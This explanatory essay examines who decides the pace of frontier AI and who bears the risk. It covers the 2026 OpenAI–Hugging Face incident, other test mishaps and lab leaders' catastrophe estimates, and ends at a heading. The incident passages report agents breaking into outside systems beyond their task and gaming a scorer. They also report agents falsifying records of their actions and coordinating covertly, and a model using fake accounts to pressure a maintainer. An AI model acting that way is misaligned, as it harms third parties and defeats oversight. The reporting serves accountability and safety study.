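# Private AI labs as risk-takers whose gambles governments and publics bear

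## Who decides how fast frontier AI advances, and who is exposed to the risk

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. At the end of 2026, three American companies lead: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (through Google DeepMind). Meta also builds large models, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. All of these companies now build agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, such as writing software or searching the web.

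Much of the benefit of frontier AI goes to people who never pay for it. The possible harms range from hacking and false information, which have already happened, to loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of their developers and governments and nobody can stop or correct them. People disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is and whether slowing down would help. There is much less dispute that a small number of people in a handful of companies decide how fast to advance.

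### The decisions that set the pace

Four decisions matter most, and each lab makes them repeatedly. The most expensive is when to start a training run (the long computation that produces or improves a model) and how large to make the run. Labs can also hold a run back. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models after a security incident that summer, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

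A lab also decides how much of its research to hand to AI. Progress speeds up as AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Over the Labor Day weekend of 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to accelerate its own research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post at about the same time on the dangers of that acceleration. Pachocki asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

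Labs then decide what to run internally before anyone outside has seen it, and the public notices this decision least. A lab can give an unreleased model computing power, tools and access to internal systems for months. Release is the last of the four decisions and the only one that customers see.

Formally, authority over frontier AI labs works as it does in any company. Investors supply the money, the chief executive runs the company, and a board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Google's lab answers to the management of Alphabet, a listed company. Anthropic's founders set up a trust to elect part of its board. OpenAI's arrangements are the best documented, mostly because people have fought over them in public. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, reported that allies of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now fill the board that has the power to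 fire him.

The same account describes how an outside investor, Microsoft, could block OpenAI's most drastic promise of restraint. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was at OpenAI when Microsoft invested in it in 2019. His main safety demand was a clause that would oblige OpenAI to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building human-level AI safely, and to give that rival its resources instead. As the deal closed, Amodei found out that Microsoft had a veto over any such merger.

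OpenAI employees told The New York Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the everyday security decisions and that Altman is not deeply involved, according to a Chinese account of the story by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. OpenAI also has bodies with formal responsibility for safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to three of them: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

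Employees have some power because a lab cannot easily replace them. According to that letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages to describe a case in which staff pressure worked. However, such pressure does not give anyone outside the company a vote.

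Governments have limited say over how fast frontier AI advances. No US federal law lets the government stop a training run. Bills before Congress would give it new powers over frontier AI, but none has passed. Europe has rules for AI models, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that they may not cover the model at the centre of the 2026 incident, which OpenAI had built for internal use only.

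### Externalities and the principal-agent gap

Economists have two old ideas for situations like this, and both fit imperfectly.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke dirties the laundry next door. The owner pays for the coal but not for the neighbours' washing, and so burns more coal than someone who had to pay for both. This can happen even if the owner is neither malicious nor careless. A lab choosing how many safeguards to run during a test is in a similar position, because it bears the delay the safeguards cause, while other people bear part of any harm.

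AI development also has positive externalities. If a hospital finds a treatment with the help of an AI model, the lab that built the model receives a subscription fee and patients get the rest of the benefit. A lab might therefore have too little reason to hurry. Whether labs move too fast or too slowly depends on how large and how likely the harms and benefits to others are, not just on whether they exist.

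A principal-agent gap is the difference between what people would want from someone who decides on their behalf and what the decision-maker has reason to do. Someone selling a house wants the best price, but the estate agent, who earns a small percentage, would often prefer a quick sale. Sellers cope by choosing the agent, writing the contract, watching what happens and hiring someone else if it goes badly.

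The public did not hire the frontier AI labs, cannot dismiss them, and cannot monitor them well. OpenAI nevertheless describes its mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. Outsiders have trouble checking the labs because the people with the relevant knowledge work for the labs. As Korbak and colleagues wrote, "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else."

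Governments are the closest thing the public has to a representative in these decisions, but they have several interests in the labs at once. They oversee the labs as far as the law allows, buy AI from them for offices and armies, and promote them because they want investment and growth and do not want a rival country to lead. An official who must judge a lab's gamble may work in the same building as one who is signing a contract with it. The people exposed to a lab's decisions can therefore have different interests from the government that acts for them, as well as from the lab.

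### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still ranks the break-in as the most severe event of its kind that it has found. The incident is also unusually well documented.

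The decision to run the agents was a series of mostly small decisions. In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In late May, by OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed an agent accessing the internet without permission and agents leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, although each should have been working alone. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar activity. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on-call staff investigated and decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board or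 understand what it meant.

That restart is the closest thing in the story to a single decision, and it appears from the published timeline to have been a routine one. Nobody at Hugging Face or at any regulator had any part in it.

OpenAI ran the tests for safety reasons, to learn how well its models could attack software and decide which protections they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent must find and exploit a flaw in a program. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and some may be impossible. To measure the models' full ability, the company left off its product safeguards. It also did not run its monitors of the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In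 a separate check, running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI ran protections for its customers but left them off in a test where outsiders turned out to bear much of the risk, which is an example of the externality. However, the company was also badly exposed to its own test, so it did not simply push a known risk onto others. Between 13 and 19 July the agents attacked OpenAI's own network, gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and, as Sabin reported, could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Bad incentives and misjudgement each explain some of what happened, and misjudgement would remain a problem even if the company had to pay for every harm it caused.

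The agents acted against outsiders without any person telling them to. They reached the open internet, picked up login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used these and unknown software flaws to get inside Hugging Face's production systems. Along the way, they entered a computing environment belonging to a customer of another firm, Modal Labs.

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce passing answers without solving their problems. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to catch this,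 and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected, so the break-in could not have helped them. Many agents went ahead after noting that the attack lay outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

METR's findings are good evidence about what the agents did. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The investigators got more than a thousand transcripts with the reasoning intact, and OpenAI twice invited them back to its offices when they raised questions about the data. However, OpenAI set the dates and the questions and could remove any non-public information. There was so much material that the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents it called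 "often-unreliable". Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that the wish not to scare off the next one influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, so their work provides no evidence about whether the company's managers decided well.

Hugging Face, the exposed party, discovered the break-in before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity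 on OpenAI's own systems started an investigation that led the company to its own agents a day later. OpenAI told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

Sabin reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, added that they reached one database and five customer datasets, apparently related to AI benchmarks. Hugging Face found no tampering in the software it shipped to users. Such tampering could have spread the damage to everyone who downloads from the company, and Dubach rightly warned that its absence does not prove the agents lacked the access to do it.

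Nobody died, and no service that people depend on failed, but the list of those affected has since grown. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September, a wider review had led OpenAI to notify dozens of third parties about its models' behaviour online, including getting round access controls and posting unwanted material on other people's sites, which the company calls "agent spam".

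On 29 September The New York Times reported that, months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper had seen the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures as a result comes from the workers. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) contains the opening of the article. According to 杨, a spokesman for OpenAI replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and had already slowed some of its AI development.

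These warnings deserve considerable weight because they concerned monitoring during tests, the same gap OpenAI had identified in August. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But any fast-growing company receives warnings, and newspapers report the ones that come true. It is also unclear whether the monitoring the two employees had in mind would have caught these agents. The executives' reported answer is harder to discount, because they weighed the warning against a release date, and keeping that date benefits the company.

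Outside authorities became involved after the incident. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September with new evidence that the agents' activity was wider than OpenAI first disclosed, and raised reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Amodei, who now heads a competitor, has used the incident to argue for pacing. OpenAI chose its own remedies. In August it said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were unclear. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

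Like OpenAI, Anthropic learned late what its models had done. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real third-party systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering material for METR.

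### A false tip and a government test

On 18 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were inside its own network, a much smaller event took place in Philadelphia. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

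The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam; it had never reached an investigator. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) carries a statement in which the department reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, places the tip's category of behaviour among those with minimal real-world impact. That seems right as to damage, but the damage was prevented by a spam filter that Anthropic had no part in. The company also decided when the police would hear of the tip and which details of similar cases to make public. It left out the names of the organisations involved,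 partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had briefed the White House and notified each government agency concerned.

A test in Britain the same month complicates the view that private labs take the risks and the public bears them, because a government body ran it. The UK AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model's cyber safeguards were switched off, and the institute chose to give it a live internet connection, which was standard practice there at the time but has since been dropped. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software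 project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted.

In this case, a state institute took the risk. It had no product to ship and no shareholders, and its whole purpose was to protect the public from this technology. It still exposed people to a danger they hadn't agreed to, because it wanted to test the model's capabilities and misjudged how the model would behave. This suggests that moving decisions from companies to governments may not solve the problem. The case also shows that a public body can be more open about its mistakes. The institute published its report on 4 August, within weeks of the test, and later published a second investigation of what had gone wrong.

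### Three questions for any case

A useful account of a decision identifies the person or office that made it, what they knew at the time, and whether they had the power to stop. "The company" is usually too vague. In the OpenAI case, the people who decided included executives with a release date and on-call staff with an alert in front of them.

Everyone the decision could have hurt was exposed to the risk, including those who escaped by luck. The decider should be counted too if the harm could have reached them, since a party that shares the danger has some reason to be careful.

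It matters when people are told about a risk, because those who hear beforehand can object or prepare, and after that they can only deal with the damage. Hugging Face found its intruder by itself, and the Philadelphia police learned of their false tip when the company that had caused it chose to call.

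## Reading the catastrophe probabilities that lab leaders give

The leaders of the frontier labs warned the public about one danger in advance. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a "global priority". *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war* (Gendron, 2023) reported it on 30 May. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people with very different expectations could sign it. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed it, told Fortune (2026) in August 2026 that the chance is "not zero", which is consistent with both one in ten and one in a million.

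Some leaders and researchers go further and state a probability that AI will lead to catastrophe, which insiders call p(doom). The number means little unless readers know which catastrophe the speaker has in mind, by when, and what the speaker expects other people to do about it.

### Event, period and assumptions

Some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The often-repeated 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is vaguer than any of these. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on 17 September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two numbers add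 up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed or merely disappointing future, so they look like a rough split between good and bad outcomes rather than a forecast of extinction.

Amodei's number has also been fairly stable. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that the risk of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%", and that October he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. His upper figure stayed the same over the next two years even though AI changed enormously, which suggests that he was expressing a settled level of worry more than updating an estimate.

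He also gave no time frame. A 10% chance of extinction by 2035 calls for a different response from a 10% chance by 2100. Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models, gave one in March 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years. The exchange appears in a collection of dated quotations by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The group has an incentive to pick alarming remarks, so the collection is useful for checking who said what and when, but not for judging what the industry believes overall.

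It is hardest to tell what a speaker assumes about safety work and regulation. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic, because a high risk would push humanity to work together against it. Amodei made a similar assumption at Davos, where, according to the World Economic Forum, he said people can address the danger if they all work together. If a low estimate already assumes that governments will act, officials can't use it as a reason not to act. A high estimate that assumes nobody reacts covers only one possible course of events, and the overall chance of disaster may be lower.

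These numbers are judgements, not calculations. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the risk at 10 to 20% and calls any such estimate "a wild guess". In June 2024 he said that he thought the risk was above 50%, but gave a lower figure publicly because other people thought it was lower. His public estimate is therefore his own view adjusted towards theirs. The adjustment may well make it more accurate, but it also means that treating his and his colleagues' estimates as independent counts some opinions twice.

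### The Coxon resignation

These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The post drew more than 110 million views within days.

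Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to.

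Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. Another was a July 2026 letter in which more than a thousand employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. This time, though, a senior scientist still at the company publicly agreed with the warning. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

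The Nairobi Law Monthly reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about systems that might soon develop and improve themselves. His 10% is therefore mostly about AI that nobody has built yet, a qualification that much of the coverage left out. Coxon's central claim was about what people in the labs believe. Hubinger's reply is strong evidence for that claim, but much weaker evidence that the belief is right.

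The next day Paul Christiano became a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints the company's board. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He had long expected AI to advance relatively gradually and to be made safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he now warned that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

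That sentence is conditional, and newspapers often quote it without the "if". Christiano also gave an overall estimate of a 4% risk over the next year and 15% over the next three. This estimate is much lower than the conditional warning sounds because it allows for the chance that superintelligence takes longer to arrive or that alignment improves first. The two figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so to reach 15% the risk must rise to nearly 6% in each of the second and third years. This calculation is probably more precise than he intended, since he wrote that the numbers express his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that no precise model produced them.

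### Six statements side by side

Sam Altman, one of the most powerful people in the industry, gives no percentage. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", but also that he did not want to "go too doomer" and that things had gone well so far. In October 2025, he had answered "Yes" when asked whether he still saw superintelligence as the greatest threat to mankind's existence. That answer does not show how likely he thinks that catastrophe is, because even the greatest threat could be unlikely.

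Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calls the risk "non-zero" and precise percentages "nonsense because no one knows", according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a second-hand summary of an interview. His objection to precision is reasonable, but a chief executive who approves a large training run has in effect judged the risk acceptable, and declining to give a number makes that judgement harder for outsiders to examine.

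| Speaker and occasion | Number | Event | Period | Assumptions and kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, on stage, 17 September 2025 (Axios) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Rough split between good and bad; elsewhere he says joint effort can address the risk |
| Elon Musk, answering Senator Cruz, March 2025 (ControlAI) | 10 to 20% | Annihilation of humanity | 5 to 10 years | Off-the-cuff answer with no stated conditions |
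| Evan Hubinger, post on X, 8 September 2026 (Axios) | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Personal belief; mostly about future, self-improving systems |
| Paul Christiano, written statement, September 2026 (Christiano) | 4%; 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | Subjective, all things considered; his starker warning applies only if alignment does not improve |
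| Sam Altman, interview, 2 September 2026 (Axios) | None | Unspecified; "unknown waters" | None | Expects progress on safety to set the pace from now on |
| Demis Hassabis, interview with Mike Allen (TeamDay) | "Non-zero" | Catastrophe from AI | None | Rejects precise percentages |

Only Musk and Hubinger are estimating roughly the same thing, so it would be a mistake to average the column or to say that lab leaders put the chance of extinction at 10 to 25%.

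### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour dominant companies like them. Both motives are plausible, since investors may conclude that a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and a large lab can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing in June and, Nolan reported, was hoping for a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays a different complaint, that speculation about the future distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination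 and loss of privacy.

The main reply is that the beliefs are older than the companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei said in 2017, about four years before Anthropic was founded, that he saw no reason in principle why advanced AI couldn't destroy humanity. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked in 2011 about the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". His company had little to sell then. The researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that such concerns go back decades and that the idea of a corporate stunt is "demonstrably false", according to the record on openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

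Coxon's finances support the same conclusion. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gains nothing if the company's valuation rises. But he still holds shares in OpenAI, which could gain value from general excitement about AI.

This history makes it hard to believe that the founders invented the fear to sell products, but it doesn't show whether they are right. People who thought AI could become powerful enough to be dangerous were more likely than others to found or join an AI lab, so wide agreement inside the labs partly reflects who chose to work there. A sincere belief can also be commercially useful, and a company can choose when to voice it. Companies can also have incentives to understate the danger. Coxon wrote that executives tone down their private views when they speak to the press, and a company preparing to list its shares has to describe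 its risks in a prospectus that investors will read closely.

The part of the charge about regulation is easier to test, because an official can check whether the rules a lab supports would slow that lab down or only its competitors.

### Estimates from outside the labs

Famous individuals' estimates are a poor guide to outside opinion because they cover the whole range. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks it is effectively zero. Surveys with fixed definitions are more useful. The best recent one is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) the same carefully worded questions.

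Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel considered this catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The answers cover two possible worlds: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

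| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger puts the chance of extinction by 2036 above 10%, which is much higher than the panel's estimate. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives 5% by 2050 to a catastrophe defined much more broadly than extinction. Extinction within a few years would count as one of the panel's catastrophes, so the experts' figure for extinction alone can be no higher. However, the panel's question leaves out a loss of control in which few people die, which Christiano's estimate would include.

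Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. Many people in the labs expect something like the rapid world, and an expert who assumes that world instead of the slow one gives a risk estimate about five times higher over the longer periods. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. If he is right, the condition in Christiano's warning will never be met, at least by these companies. But it has become riskier to assume a low limit on what AI can do. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models.

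The panel's superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. The well-known gap between the two groups concerns the very worst outcomes, and the evidence for it is older. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The groups were chosen because they disagreed, so their estimates show how far apart informed people could be, not what was typical.

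News reports still cite a 2022 survey in which the research project AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The typical answer was 5%, but it rose to 10% when the question named loss of human control as the cause. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The researchers' answers evidently depended a good deal on the wording.

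No forecaster has a track record of predicting the end of the world, but some have one on nearer-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants in 2022, and 38 of its questions had been settled by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Both groups did badly on AI progress, with superforecasters having given an average chance of 9.7% to advances that then happened, and experts 24.6%, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that in November 2025 the expert panel was still far more conservative about capabilities than the lab leaders. This is a good reason to pay more attention to the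 rapid row of the table, but not to think that the outsiders are wrong about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

### What 10% in ten years would mean to a safety regulator

Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that members of the public should not face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 from an activity imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

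We can compare Hubinger's estimate with HSE's limit by treating the estimate as exactly 10% and converting it to a yearly risk. If the chance of disaster, *p*, is the same every year, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *p*)^10. Setting that equal to 0.90 gives *p* = 1 − 0.90^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Everyone dies in the event Hubinger describes, so this is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it, and it is about 105 times HSE's limit.

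HSE also puts the background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, at about one in a hundred a year. The risk Hubinger estimates would roughly double that.

The comparison is informative because the gap is so large. Even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the risk is still about ten times the limit. It falls within the limit only if the chance of extinction over the decade is no more than about 0.1%.

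By the same calculation, the experts' median of a 5% chance by 2050 is about 0.21% a year. If only the minimum of one person in ten dies, the average person's risk is about 2 in 10,000 a year, twice the limit. With their median for slow progress, the risk is about 0.4 in 10,000, below the limit. So by the experts' estimates, whether AI would pass this test may depend on how fast it advances.

The comparison misleads in several ways. HSE's limits are meant for hazards such as chemical plants, where engineers can study failures and estimate how often they happen. Hubinger's number is a personal belief about machines that do not exist yet. HSE calls the limits guidelines and says that they "rarely bite", because public concern usually determines first whether a risk is acceptable. Spreading the risk evenly at 1.05% a year also doesn't match what Hubinger said. If the risk from today's models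 is low, most of his 10% falls in later years, which may leave more time to prevent it.

HSE would normally rule out an activity that exceeds its limit on individual risk, whatever the benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it. Supporters of fast development could reply that AI might cure diseases and so reduce the background risk, much as electricity kills some people each year and saves many more. But such a limit treats extinction as a very large number of separate deaths and gives no weight to the generations who would never be born.

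A regulator also licenses one plant at a time, whereas Hubinger's 10% covers every AI developer in the world. To judge a lab's next training run, an official would need to know how much that run adds to the total risk, and none of the six people in the table has estimated that.

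## Comparing the risk a company would accept with the risk a public would accept

An official who knew exactly how much danger the next training run adds would still have to decide how much to accept. Britain's safety regulator starts from a fixed limit. Economists usually weigh the danger against the potential gain, and by that method a company and a public can agree on the odds of a gamble but reach opposite decisions.

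### The basic test

Suppose a project ends in either success or disaster. A party gains V if it succeeds and loses L in a disaster, and p is the chance of disaster. The expected gain (the average result if the party could take the same gamble many times) is

(1 − p)V − pL.

A party that cares only about this average goes ahead when it is above zero. That happens when V > p(V + L), or

p < V/(V + L).

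If a firm could gain $1 trillion from a project and lose at most the $1 trillion it owns, it would accept any chance of disaster up to 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If the public would gain $10 trillion from the same project but lose $1,000 trillion in a disaster, its limit would be 10/1,010, or about 1%. When the true chance is between 1% and 50%, the firm would go ahead with a project that the public would refuse, even if the firm judged the odds correctly.

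All four amounts are guesses. The firm's prize is the easiest to defend, since Anthropic alone has hoped for a valuation approaching $2 trillion. The firm's potential loss matters just as much as its prize. A firm with $3 trillion of its own at stake would accept a risk of only 25% for the same prize, while a start-up with $100 billion to lose would accept 91%.

The figure of $1,000 trillion for the public's loss is probably too low. It comes to $125,000 for each of the world's 8 billion people, whereas American estimates of the value of a life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks, are around $10 million. At $10 million a life, the public's limit would fall to about 1 in 8,000. The figure of $10 trillion for the public's gain is probably too low as well. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a technology that permanently raised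 output by even a few per cent would be worth far more than $10 trillion. If the loss stayed at $1,000 trillion, a gain of $100 trillion would raise the limit to 9%.

When the loss is much larger than the gain, the limit is close to V/L, so doubling the gain roughly doubles the acceptable risk and doubling the loss roughly halves it. The 1% figure therefore deserves little trust. The finding that the firm would accept a higher risk than the public is more reliable, because it requires only that the firm's possible loss be smaller, relative to its possible gain, than the public's.

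The test also assumes that a party that declines the gamble keeps its current position. This is often false for a firm with rivals, which may lose its market if it declines.

### Leaders who share the danger

A cap on a company's losses does not protect its leaders from extinction, which would kill them along with everyone else. Money is an especially weak explanation for why a billionaire would take that risk, because another billion would change little in their life. So if lab leaders knowingly run a risk of extinction that the public would refuse, part of the reason must be their beliefs, goals or attitudes to risk.

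In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) rules out ignorance as the reason lab leaders accept the risk, since they have talked about the danger for years. Häggström suggests instead that they may think someone else will build the technology anyway, believe humanity is better off if their own company gets there first, have a macho confidence that they can handle it, or be responding to ordinary commercial pressure, but admits that guessing at their psychology is "fraught". There is also a selection effect that requires no unusual psychology. People who find the gamble unacceptable tend not to found labs, and some of those who join one leave, as Jacob Coxon did.

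The objection is much weaker for disasters short of extinction. An AI-assisted attack that shut down hospitals across a country could kill thousands of people without harming anyone in a lab's management. For harms of that size, the calculation in dollars describes the decision fairly well.

### Benefits that firms do not keep

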